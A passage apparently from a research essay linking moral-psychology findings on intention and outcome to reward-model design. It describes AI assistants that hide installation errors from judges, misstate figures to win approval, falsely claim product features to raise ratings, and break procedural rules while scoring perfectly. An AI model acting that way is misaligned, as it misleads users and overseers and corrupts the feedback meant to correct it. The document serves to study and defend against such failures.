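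Changing the agent's carelessness directly, as Nobes and Martin did, is more informative, but earlier attempts had mixed results. Several used a story from 1989 in which a man called Garmess comes home, hears noises upstairs and shoots a suspected intruder. Participants rated Garmess's blame at 3.61 out of 10 when the dead man turned out to be a burglar, and at 5.78 when he turned out to be a family friend. Enzle and Hawkins (1992) had Garmess use a baseball bat instead of a gun, which people consider less negligent, and the difference disappeared. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis (2004) repeated this experiment and found a difference with either weapon, and a slight one even when Garmess was unarmed and only called out.

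Nobes and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 people. The weapon and the victim's identity had only slight effects, while perceived negligence had a substantial effect on punishment, blame and wrongness. They then tested 241 people with stronger contrasts, in which Garmess was armed or unarmed and the suspected intruder was harmed or unharmed. Outcome now had a strong direct effect on punishment, but its effect on blame and wrongness still came mainly through perceived negligence.

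The large effects of outcome come mostly from questions about punishment and from stories in which somebody dies. Outcomes often have little effect on blame. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Robbennolt (2000), which found an average correlation of 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. Cushman, Kneer and Machery, and Nobes and colleagues all found that outcomes affect punishment. Cushman didn't measure perceived carelessness, but the others did, and they found that it explains only part of the effect.

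### When a good choice leads to more punishment

Martin and Cushman identified a case that is hard to explain by perceived carelessness. A doctor can choose between two treatments for a patient's hearing problem, one with a 66% chance of full recovery and one with a 33% chance. If the treatment fails, he can publish a prestigious paper, so he has a selfish reason to pick the worse one. He picks the better one, but it fails. In a second version, the doctor learns that the patient is allergic to a medicine needed for the worse treatment, so he can only use the better one, which also fails.

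The doctor who had a choice has given clear evidence of good intentions, whereas the other doctor might have picked the selfish option if he could. Yet across four stories of this kind, participants punished the agent who had a choice slightly more, with an average of 2.93 compared with 2.43 on a nine-point scale. A second experiment produced a similar gap. Other participants thought that agents with a choice had played a larger part in causing the bad result, at 3.64 compared with 2.93, and had been more likely to intend a good one.

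The effect is small, with a Cohen's d of 0.22, and average punishment was low in both versions. It also applies only to punishment. When Martin and Cushman asked about moral character, participants rated the agent who had made a good choice higher than the one who had no choice.

This complicates the ultimatum game results, where responders were angrier about an unequal split if the proposer could have offered a fair one. Having a worse alternative makes the doctor look like a better person but also more responsible for the failure. A reward model trained on punishment ratings would score the doctor's free choice slightly below the forced one. If a system trained on those scores could influence which options it had, it would have a small incentive to avoid being the one who decides.

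### When intention counts for less

The experiments so far all involve somebody getting hurt. In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) compared harm with what psychologists call purity violations, such as incest and eating taboo substances. They asked 241 people to rate one story each on a seven-point scale of moral wrongness. In the accidental versions, the agent did not know the relevant fact, for instance that a sexual partner was a sibling.

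| Type of act | Intentional | Accidental | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6.68 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| Eating taboo substances | 6.29 | 5.28 | 1.01 |

People judged an agent much less harshly for causing harm in innocent ignorance, but such ignorance did rather little to soften their judgement of incest. Young and Saxe then tested some obvious explanations with 320 more people. They found no difference between the harm and incest stories in how upsetting people found them, or in how much control, knowledge and intent people saw in the agent.

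*Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) of when intentions affect moral judgement, questions the 2011 result. It cites two later studies, by Kupfer and colleagues (2020) and by Kollareth and Russell (2022), which matched the information about intent more closely across the two kinds of act and found that intent mattered equally for both. A forthcoming study in Iran, where purity norms are prominent, found the same. The review also points out that people can feel disgust at an accidental act without condemning the person who did it, just as they would be horrified by a stabbing before knowing whether it was deliberate. Kupfer co-wrote two of these three studies, so the review is not an independent assessment, but the newer experiments do make the 2011 result look less general than its title suggests.

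Other limits seem more firmly established. People judge accidental harm more harshly when they are doing a second demanding task at the same time. They can still report that the harm was accidental, but they give that fact less weight. Time pressure also makes people rely more on what they can observe directly. This could matter for reward models, because labellers often work quickly. The contractors who compared Atari and robot clips took only seconds, though they were judging movements and had little reason to think about intentions.

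Judgements also vary with who is judging and who is being judged. According to the review, children around age three often blame accidents and deliberate harms equally, and people over about 60 condemn accidents more than younger adults do. People excuse relatives and members of their own group more readily than strangers. In a study by Barrett and colleagues (2016), participants in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave intentions more weight than participants in eight small-scale societies did.

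Nobes and colleagues question the usual interpretation of such cultural comparisons. In one of the stories from the 2016 study, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the face. Someone who condemns him may be ignoring his intentions, or may think he should have watched where he was going. The two views lead to the same rating here, but would lead to different ratings if he had been careful. Fitting a reward model to many stories like this one wouldn't reveal which view the labellers held.

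Kupfer and colleagues propose that people try to work out a wrongdoer's state of mind when the expected benefits justify the effort and social risk. This would explain why intentions might matter more for choosing a partner than for punishing one, and it fits the finding that judgements of character depend heavily on motives. But the proposal is broad enough to fit most patterns after the fact, so it is more useful for summarising the evidence than for making precise predictions.

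People blame an agent much less for a harmful outcome the agent couldn't control, but lack of control reduces their praise for a helpful outcome by a smaller amount. Similarly, believing that an act was intentional increases blame for a bad act more than praise for a good one. A model that adjusts praise and blame equally for luck would therefore describe most people's judgements poorly.

### Side effects and means

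If labellers give intention some weight, asking them about it directly and recording the answer as a separate label could help, but the answer may itself depend on the result. In two versions of a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment but not caring about that. Most people thought that he had brought about the effect intentionally when it was harmful, but most thought that he hadn't when it was beneficial.

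This asymmetry is known as the Knobe effect. Cushman says people seem to treat foresight as enough for intention when an act deserves blame, but not when it deserves praise. One explanation, which fits Alicke's theory, is that readers may condemn the chairman first and then adjust their view of his state of mind. Another is that they may think a decent person would care about damaging the environment, so carrying on regardless reveals something about him that indifference to a benefit doesn't. On either explanation, whether an agent acted on purpose is partly a moral question, and people's answers aren't neutral data about the agent's aims.

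Many people also distinguish between harm as a side effect and harm as a means to an end. The standard illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, they can stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. Both acts sacrifice one person to save five, but people tend to object much more to the push. Diverting the trolley causes a death that the agent would gladly avoid, while pushing the man works only because the trolley hits him. The push also involves direct physical force, so comparing these cases can't establish how much of the objection comes from using someone as a means.

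Cushman's welding experiment also compares agents who foresee harm without wanting it with agents who both foresee and want it. Desire affected ratings of wrongness a bit more than half as much as belief did. People therefore condemn harm that an agent foresaw and merely accepted, and they condemn it more if the agent wanted it. On the whole, they judge agents more severely for expecting harm they don't want than for wanting harm they don't expect.

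For a reward model, whether a result is a means or a side effect depends on the agent's plan. Suppose one assistant deletes a colleague's files to free up disk space, and another deletes them so that the colleague will miss a deadline. The action and the result can be identical, and both assistants may have foreseen the missed deadline. The plans differ because only the first would still have made sense if the colleague had kept a backup.

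### Judging people and machines

In all the experiments described so far, participants judged human beings. They might judge an AI system differently, either because they doubt that it has intentions or because they don't think its intentions matter.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of experiments in which some participants read a scenario involving a person and others read the same scenario with a machine in the person's place. The scenarios included failed tsunami warnings, discrimination and surveillance. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

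If this applies to labellers, a preference dataset about AI behaviour would contain less information about intention than the vignette studies suggest, even if the record made the system's aims clear. Some labellers would see no reason to judge purchases B and C differently, because a machine produced the same false figure in both.

The finding is plausible because Kupfer and colleagues report in their review that when intentions are hard to establish, people rely on results instead. Machines have long been an extreme case of this. European law treats them similarly, since manufacturers can be liable for harm from a defective product whatever anyone intended.

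But these experiments predate the wide use of chat assistants. Unlike a failed warning system, a language model can give reasons for what it did. It can write, for example, that it raised a figure so that the manager would approve the purchase. People may well treat such a sentence as evidence of an intention, or they may dismiss it as mere output, so it is uncertain how far the 2021 result applies to systems now trained with reward models.

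It may also be unclear whom people are judging. Kupfer and colleagues describe an old rule in British and American law under which owners were not liable the first time their dog bit someone, because they had no way of knowing that it was dangerous. Many jurisdictions now hold the owner responsible for the first bite as well. Both rules concern the owner's liability, and the dog's motives are irrelevant. People who read about a harmful AI system may likewise be judging the company that released it. They would then care about the company's precautions and not about what the system was trying to do, but the reward model would still be trained on their low rating as a judgement of the system's behaviour.

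## What comparisons of outcomes can and cannot teach a reward model

A reward model that receives only the outcome has to give purchases B and C the same score, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. But most people would presumably judge the lie in C more harshly than the misreading in B.

The proof is short. Let x be the history of an episode and o(x) its outcome. A reward model that receives only the outcome computes some function f of o(x). If two histories b and c have the same outcome, then:

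r(b) − r(c) = f(o(b)) − f(o(c)) = 0

P(b preferred to c) = σ(0) = 0.5

The argument assumes nothing about f, so a larger neural network would make the same prediction. It also holds for any amount of data.

Suppose 90% of judges prefer b, the honest mistake. A prediction of 0.5 adds log 2, or about 0.693, to the loss for every comparison, whichever history the judge picked. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural.) A model that received a history showing the difference could score b higher than c by log 9, or about 2.2 points, and so predict the 90% correctly. Its average loss would be:

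−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.325

This is the lowest average loss possible if nothing in the data indicates which judges will disagree. A million more comparisons would leave the outcome-only model's loss at 0.693.

A loss of 0.693 is also the best possible result when judges are evenly split, in which case there is nothing to learn. Developers can distinguish the two situations by showing the same pair to many judges. If 90% of them agree and the model still predicts 50%, its input probably lacks something that the judges used.

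### Averaging over histories

The limit also affects comparisons between different outcomes. In the ultimatum game, the best outcome-only prediction for the 8/2 split was the average of the two rejection rates (44% and 9%), or 26.5%. This prediction has an average loss of about 0.578 nats, compared with 0.494 for predicting both rates correctly. Developers could easily overlook a gap of 0.08 nats, even though the prediction is wrong by 17.5 percentage points in each game.

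*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a more general result about hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss combines judgements across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

This averaging can reward behaviour that judges dislike. Suppose judges prefer an approved purchase to no purchase 90% of the time if the assistant was honest, but only 20% of the time if it lied. If the assistant was honest in three quarters of the training cases, judges prefer the approved purchase 72.5% of the time overall, and an outcome-only model scores it 0.97 points above no purchase. A policy trained on this model gets the same score when it lies to get approval, although the judges' preferences in those cases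 correspond to a score 1.39 points below no purchase. If the policy then lies more often, retraining the reward model on new comparisons will lower the score for all approved purchases, including those where the assistant was honest.

### Putting the history into the outcome

Someone could object that these examples describe the outcome too narrowly. The manager's false belief is also a result of the episode, and Sen's comprehensive outcomes include the act of choice. If the description of the outcome includes the entire history, every judgement about histories is also a judgement about outcomes, and the limit no longer applies.

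This is correct, but it means giving the model a different input, and the data then have to cover many more cases. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts about the process might matter, such as whether the assistant checked its figures. A single end result could then count as more than a million different outcomes. No dataset will include them all, so the model has to generalise from the ones in its data.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, similarly doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. That growth alone doesn't show that such rewards can't be learned, since neural networks often generalise well from a tiny fraction of possible inputs. But redescribing the outcome to include its history doesn't guarantee that they will generalise well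 in this case.

Redescription also fails to distinguish B from C if the record contains only the report, which is identical in both cases. Adding "the assistant knew the true figure" to case C would separate them, but someone would have to find that out first.

A reward model can therefore fail to learn a judgement about process for at least three reasons. Its input may lack the deciding fact, that fact and the outcome may always vary together in its training data, or it may learn the judgement in a form that fails in new cases. More data of the same kind won't solve the first two problems.

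### Facts missing from the input

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. A program compared pairs of trajectories using a known reward that took the food into account. The researchers fitted reward models to these comparisons, some with information about the food in their input and some without, and then trained policies on the reward models.

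The robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts with the information and 4.0% without it. It usually failed without the information because it learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The success rate with the information depends on the set-up, and was only 60.3% in another of their experiments, but that is still far above 4.0%.

A policy trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food. It could learn to hold the spoon steady because the reward still depended on what happened to the food. The poor result therefore came from the reward model's missing information rather than the policy's.

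The reward model also compensated for the missing information by giving more weight to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affected the true reward. The proof above applies when two inputs are identical, but real inputs usually differ in incidental ways. If honest reports happen to be longer than dishonest ones in the training data, for example, a reward model that can't detect dishonesty may reward length.

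In the feeding experiment, the program that made the comparisons had the information the reward model lacked. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the case where the human judge sees only part of the episode.

### When process and outcome go together

Even a complete record doesn't help if the training data never separate the process from the outcome. Suppose a reward model gives p points for honesty and q points for a good result. In the training data, every honest assistant gets a good result and every dishonest one gets a bad result. If judges prefer the honest assistant 95% of the time, the data show only that:

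p + q = log 19 ≈ 2.94

A model with p = 2.94 and q = 0 fits perfectly, and so does a model with p = 0 and q = 2.94. But when judges compare a dishonest assistant that got a good result with an honest one that got a bad result, the first model predicts that 5% will prefer the dishonest assistant, while the second predicts 95%.

More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise, but matched pairs, which differ in only one factor, can determine p and q separately. If judges prefer the honest assistant 90% of the time when both get the same result, then p is about 2.20 and q is about 0.75. The model then predicts that about 19% of judges will prefer the dishonest assistant when it gets the better result.

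*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of confusion with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so a reward model could predict every preference from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave the higher score to the correct trajectory.

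| Task | Numerical input, original colours | Numerical input, swapped colours | Images, original colours | Images, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

A model that relied only on colour would get every swapped case wrong. The model for pulling got nearly all of them wrong with images, but most of them right with numerical input. Colour and size fit the training data equally well, so which cue a model uses depends on things like the task and the form of the input.

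Hwang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on two tasks at once. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved its accuracy with swapped colours only slightly. When they also supplied a reason for each preference ("the cube is larger") and used a training method that tied the preference to this reason, accuracy on the picking task rose to 82%. A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, so people's explanations might help less.

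A few exceptions in the data may not be enough either. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with misleading patterns. In one, the agent had to cross a row of lava to reach a goal cell. The goal was in its usual place in 90% of training environments but could be elsewhere in the test. Policies trained on a standard reward model earned an average of 3.51 points in the test. A method that chose more informative comparisons, and used them to rank whole sets of trajectories, raised this to 7.21. The evidence for the method is modest, because each task had five runs and two of the six tasks showed little or no improvement.

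This problem could be common for reward models that judge process, because careful and honest work usually leads to better results. A random sample of episodes would contain few in which careful work failed or careless work succeeded by luck, so developers may have to construct such cases.

### Good test scores and bad behaviour

A reward model can also score well on held-out comparisons but be a poor guide for training. Tien and colleagues fitted models to 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks and included all the relevant information in the input.

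| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Most feeding trajectories in the training data approached the mouth from the front. The reward model should have rewarded a small distance between spoon and mouth, but it rewarded a low signed difference between their positions. The two are nearly equivalent in front of the face. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the model gave even higher scores to a spoon moving behind the person's head.

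The policy training itself had worked. Under the learned reward, the policy trained on it scored 277 points, while a policy trained on the true reward scored only 124. Under the true reward, the first policy scored −27 points and the second scored 129.

The reaching task partly resembles the coloured cubes. Fast movement was weakly associated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved its performance. The same fix didn't solve the feeding problem, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had learned the wrong relationship to it.

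Test accuracy was a poor predictor of the policy's behaviour. In some experiments, reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the situations in the training data, but this made it behave even worse.

The same thing could happen with a reward model that penalises every lie in its test set. If the only dishonest reports in its training data are plainly false, the model may not penalise a report that is accurate but misleading. A test set from the same source wouldn't reveal this, but a policy trained on the model might learn to write misleading reports because they score well.

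The itch-scratching task suggests that some facts are hard to learn even when all their components are in the input. To count as scratching, the robot had to touch a point far enough from the previous one without pressing too hard. More data, larger models and the removal of irrelevant inputs didn't make the robot succeed. Its performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input stating directly whether it had scratched. Whether an assistant deceived someone also depends on several facts at different times, so a reward model might struggle to work it out from a detailed log.

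### Judgements that single-step rewards cannot express

Many reward models for robots and games score each step separately and add up the scores. A reward is Markov, or Markovian, if it depends only on the current situation and action, and sometimes the next situation. Such a reward can partly reflect process, since it can penalise an action that causes no harm. But it can't represent every preference between trajectories.

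Suppose an assistant sends a client two emails and should mention a fee in exactly one of them. Never mentioning it would mislead the client, and mentioning it twice would be annoying. The input for the second email doesn't include the first. Let tell₁ and skip₁ be the rewards for mentioning or omitting the fee in the first email, and tell₂ and skip₂ the rewards for the second. Mentioning it once has to score higher than mentioning it twice or never:

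tell₁ + skip₂ > tell₁ + tell₂, so skip₂ > tell₂

skip₁ + tell₂ > skip₁ + skip₂, so tell₂ > skip₂

They can't both be true, so no single-step reward expresses this preference. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example, with two situations and two actions, to prove that some preferences between trajectories have no Markov reward. They prove the same for some rankings of policies and some sets of acceptable policies. One of their examples is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid. Any direction is allowed, so whether a step is right depends on the steps before it.

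These cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable Markov reward. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment.

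*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same situation). This doesn't directly help a system trained to maximise a single score. The more common solution is to change the reward's input. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that are Markov in the same set of situations used to describe the environment.

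In the email example, it is enough to add one bit to the input for the second email, recording whether the first mentioned the fee. The reward can then be 1 if exactly one of the two emails mentions the fee, and 0 otherwise. Memory could similarly let a reward model check whether an assistant kept a promise or repeated a mistake after being corrected.

Memory doesn't help with B and C if their records are identical, because the model would then remember the same things in both cases.

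### Learning what to remember

Usually nobody can list in advance everything the memory should hold. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, therefore trained a model to learn the memory and the reward together. At step t, the model sees situation sₜ and action aₜ, updates its memory m and computes a reward:

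mₜ₊₁ = δ(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

total score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ₊₁)

The update rule δ and the reward r are parts of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The researchers gave it the total score of each training trajectory, and it had to infer the reward for each step.

In one of Early and colleagues' five tasks, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure zone gives any reward, but the input shows only the agent's position. A memoryless model can't distinguish an agent with the key from one without it at the same spot. Its mean squared error in predicting total scores was 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three versions with memory. They found that the memory of their best design separated the situations before and after the agent picked up the key.

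The policy needs this information too. When Early and colleagues gave the policy the reward model's memory as an extra input, it learned to do the tasks. Policies without a memory did poorly even when trained on the true reward.

These results come from favourable conditions. A program supplied the scores, and the researchers knew beforehand that a memory of two numbers was enough. But they also tested the models with some scores swapped between trajectories. On all but one measure, their best model outperformed the memoryless model with no swapped scores until at least 30% of its own scores were swapped.

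When people provide the labels, the model's memory might also capture changes in the judge. Early and colleagues note that what a person saw earlier can affect their mood and their later evaluations. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) treats such internal states mathematically. A model fitted to these judgements could learn the judges' biases along with their considered views about how an outcome was produced.

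### Preference Transformer and its successors

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, fitted a history-dependent reward model to human comparisons. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and allows some moments to count more than others:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ wₜ(A) rₜ(A) − Σ wₜ(B) rₜ(B))

The reward rₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, while the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this becomes the standard model.

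The researchers made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves. They then trained policies on the learned rewards and measured performance with the benchmarks' own scores, or with success rates for the robot arm.

| Tasks | Memoryless model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
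| Robot arm | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

Preference Transformer did best overall in each group, but its memory doesn't fully explain why. The LSTM also used the history and did only slightly better than the memoryless model in the maze. Preference Transformer also performed well with labels from a program that added up single-step rewards. These labels contain no history-dependent judgements, so the model must have had another advantage. Kim and colleagues suggest its rewards were easier for a policy to learn from.

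A better example of the value of memory is a task where a one-legged robot had to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned. With 300 human comparisons, the robot learned to do this using Preference Transformer but not using a memoryless model.

Kim and colleagues trained policies without the weights. The policy received only rₜ at each step, so the training signal differed from the formula that predicted the judges' choices. If the judges' preference depended mainly on one crucial moment, the policy's reward might not reflect how much that moment mattered.

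Later work has changed how the model uses the history. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Verma and Metcalf (2024) took the weights from a model of how situations change over time. *PrefMMT* (2024) processes situations and actions separately before combining them. During policy training, it bases each reward on a sliding window of recent steps, as Preference Transformer does, so the input can again lack relevant facts. With a window of 100 steps, a promise made in step 1 is no longer in the input at step 101.

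*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that Preference Transformer worked poorly on trajectories longer than those in its training data. Splitting a 1,000-step trajectory into five parts made the lengths manageable, but it also created a repeating pattern in the rewards.

Many tests of new methods also leave out history-dependent judgements. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) still simulates preferences between trajectories by adding up single-step rewards and applying the Bradley–Terry formula, which it describes as standard practice. Kim and colleagues found that such labels often disagreed with their own. In the maze, for instance, they considered which way the robot was heading, but the program that generated the labels did not. A method can therefore do well on simulated preferences without showing that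 it can learn how people judge a process.

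## What the judge is shown and asked

Developers who collect human judgements must choose what record of each episode the judges see and what question they answer. Changing the question alone can reverse a label. In Cushman's welding story, the agent judged to have behaved worse wasn't the one judged to deserve more punishment. Whatever the question, judges can object to a lie only if the record lets them notice it.

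### Five records of one purchase

In the purchase example, the assistant's report is accurate in case A, mistaken in case B and deliberately false in case C. The table shows which cases a careful judge could tell apart as the record gets more detailed.

| What the record contains | Can the judge tell A from B and C? | Can the judge tell B from C? |
|---|---|---|
| The result | No, unless it includes the manager's false belief | No |
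| The actions as well | Yes, if the judge can check the report against the spreadsheet | Only if the log happens to show the true figure in use |
| The choice set as well | Yes | No better than before |
| What the assistant had seen and knew | Yes | Yes, if the record shows what it took the figure to be |
| Its written reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the reasoning is honest and complete |

A record of results alone can hide faults in how an agent achieved them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested AI agents on retail and airline tasks and counted a success as "corrupt" if the agent reached the correct end state but broke at least one of six requirements. These covered its procedure, whether it followed the user's intent and whether it answered the user's questions. By this measure, 76% of a Mistral model's retail successes and 78% of its airline successes were corrupt, as were about 27% of GPT-5's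 successes. The figures may include trivial lapses as well as serious ones, since any breach counted.

A log of actions shows such breaches, but people may not care about all of them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in episodes whose outcomes had received a perfect score. In 128 of 140 episodes with Claude, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. In 11 instances, an agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator, though its answer was right in the example given ($248 + $259 = $507). A program can find these violations, but developers still need people to decide how bad they are.

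Adding the choice set helps when judges care about what else the agent could have done. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they do, and that they may prefer a decision with a worse result if its alternatives would have gone badly less often. In the purchase example, an accurate report was possible in both B and C, so listing the options doesn't distinguish them, but it would distinguish both from a case where the spreadsheet was wrong and the assistant had no better source.

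The assistant opened the same spreadsheet in B and C, so a list of what it had seen wouldn't distinguish them either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a reward model can distinguish more histories if its input includes beliefs as well as current observations. But those beliefs are calculated from the agent's history, so identical histories produce identical beliefs. To distinguish B from C, the record must include the figure the assistant had in mind, even if the assistant misread it.

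Written reasoning might supply that figure, but an agent can misstate it, as players did in the wheel-of-fortune game.

### When the judge has to guess

Judges fill the gaps in a record with guesses. *When Your AIs Deceive You* works out what happens when developers train a reward model on the resulting judgements. Let s be the full trajectory, o(s) the part the judge sees and G(s) the value the judge would give s if she saw all of it. After seeing o(s), she assigns a probability B to each trajectory s′ that might have produced it, and judges by the average value. A standard reward model treats her answer as a judgement of s itself. With enough data, it therefore learns the following function, up to a constant:

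G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

The judge overestimates a trajectory if G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. The paper uses these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes the judge overestimate it by more on average, and has a higher average G_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy makes the judge underestimate it by less on average, but has a lower average G. It gives the judge accurate information at too high a price.

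Suppose a policy is best under G_obs but not under G. The paper proves that this policy must show at least one of the two failures relative to any policy that is best under G but not under G_obs. The proof assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same record.

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The judge reads a log. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. In one of the paper's settings, a successful installation is worth 11 points, stopping after the drivers 1 point, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5.

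Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. She values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The table shows the average true value of each policy and the average value she would assign it. It also includes a setting where CUDA rarely installs and the judge is very suspicious.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
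|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the less suspicious judge, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Training would stop favoring that policy only if the judge suspected a hidden failure more than five times out of six.

The assistant should stop, but to the very suspicious judge, stopping looks like an attempt to cover something up. Training therefore selects a policy of overjustification, in which the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the failure to show that it is hiding nothing.

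Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive, because its definition refers only to the judge's errors and the policy's scores. If overstated savings earn more reward, training might produce an assistant that lies about spreadsheets or one that habitually misreads them in its own favour. Both could meet the definition, although most people would judge them differently.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

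If developers know what a judge assumes about the parts she isn't shown, they can account for those assumptions when they fit the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tried this in four small installation problems with simulated judges. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three problems, though the paper attributes one of these successes to luck.

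In the remaining problem, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the judge's choices revealed only the average value of these two cases. A reward model could fit her choices perfectly and still reward suppressing errors far too much.

People are unlikely to assign probabilities to entire trajectories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that a judge thinks in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Her score is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she values it.

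In one of their examples, a judge reviews several pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability. Her scores then don't show how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, so a reward model that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the scores as well as one that penalizes them. Having her score one more piece of code, with a vulnerability she notices, can solve the problem. Suppose she gives it −3 points, and gives 2 points to otherwise similar code whose vulnerability she missed. Developers who know what she noticed can infer that she takes off 5 points for a vulnerability, and lower the 2 to −3.

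The same reasoning applies to lies. A reward model could learn how much judges dislike lying even if they detected only some lies, as long as developers knew which ones. The reward model would then need its own way of recognising the lies judges missed. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate what judges believe, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### Judging after the consequences

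Another option is to delay the judgement until the judge knows more. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the consequences of the advice before asking for the judgement.

In the main task, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products. The chatbot could see their prices and features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared the service of two chatbots. It either made the comparison immediately or first learned whether the product it chose met the customer's requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for this task and 11,000 for each of two others, recommending restaurants and advising on courses.

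Chatbots trained on immediate feedback earned higher and higher satisfaction ratings while customers' purchases got worse. In one example, such a chatbot claimed two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none of the products had it.

The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

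| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots about equally, so these ratings did not reveal the difference in utility. But a language model supplied all the training comparisons, and both chatbots learned from them directly, without a separate reward model. Simulated tests with a reward model showed a similar pattern.

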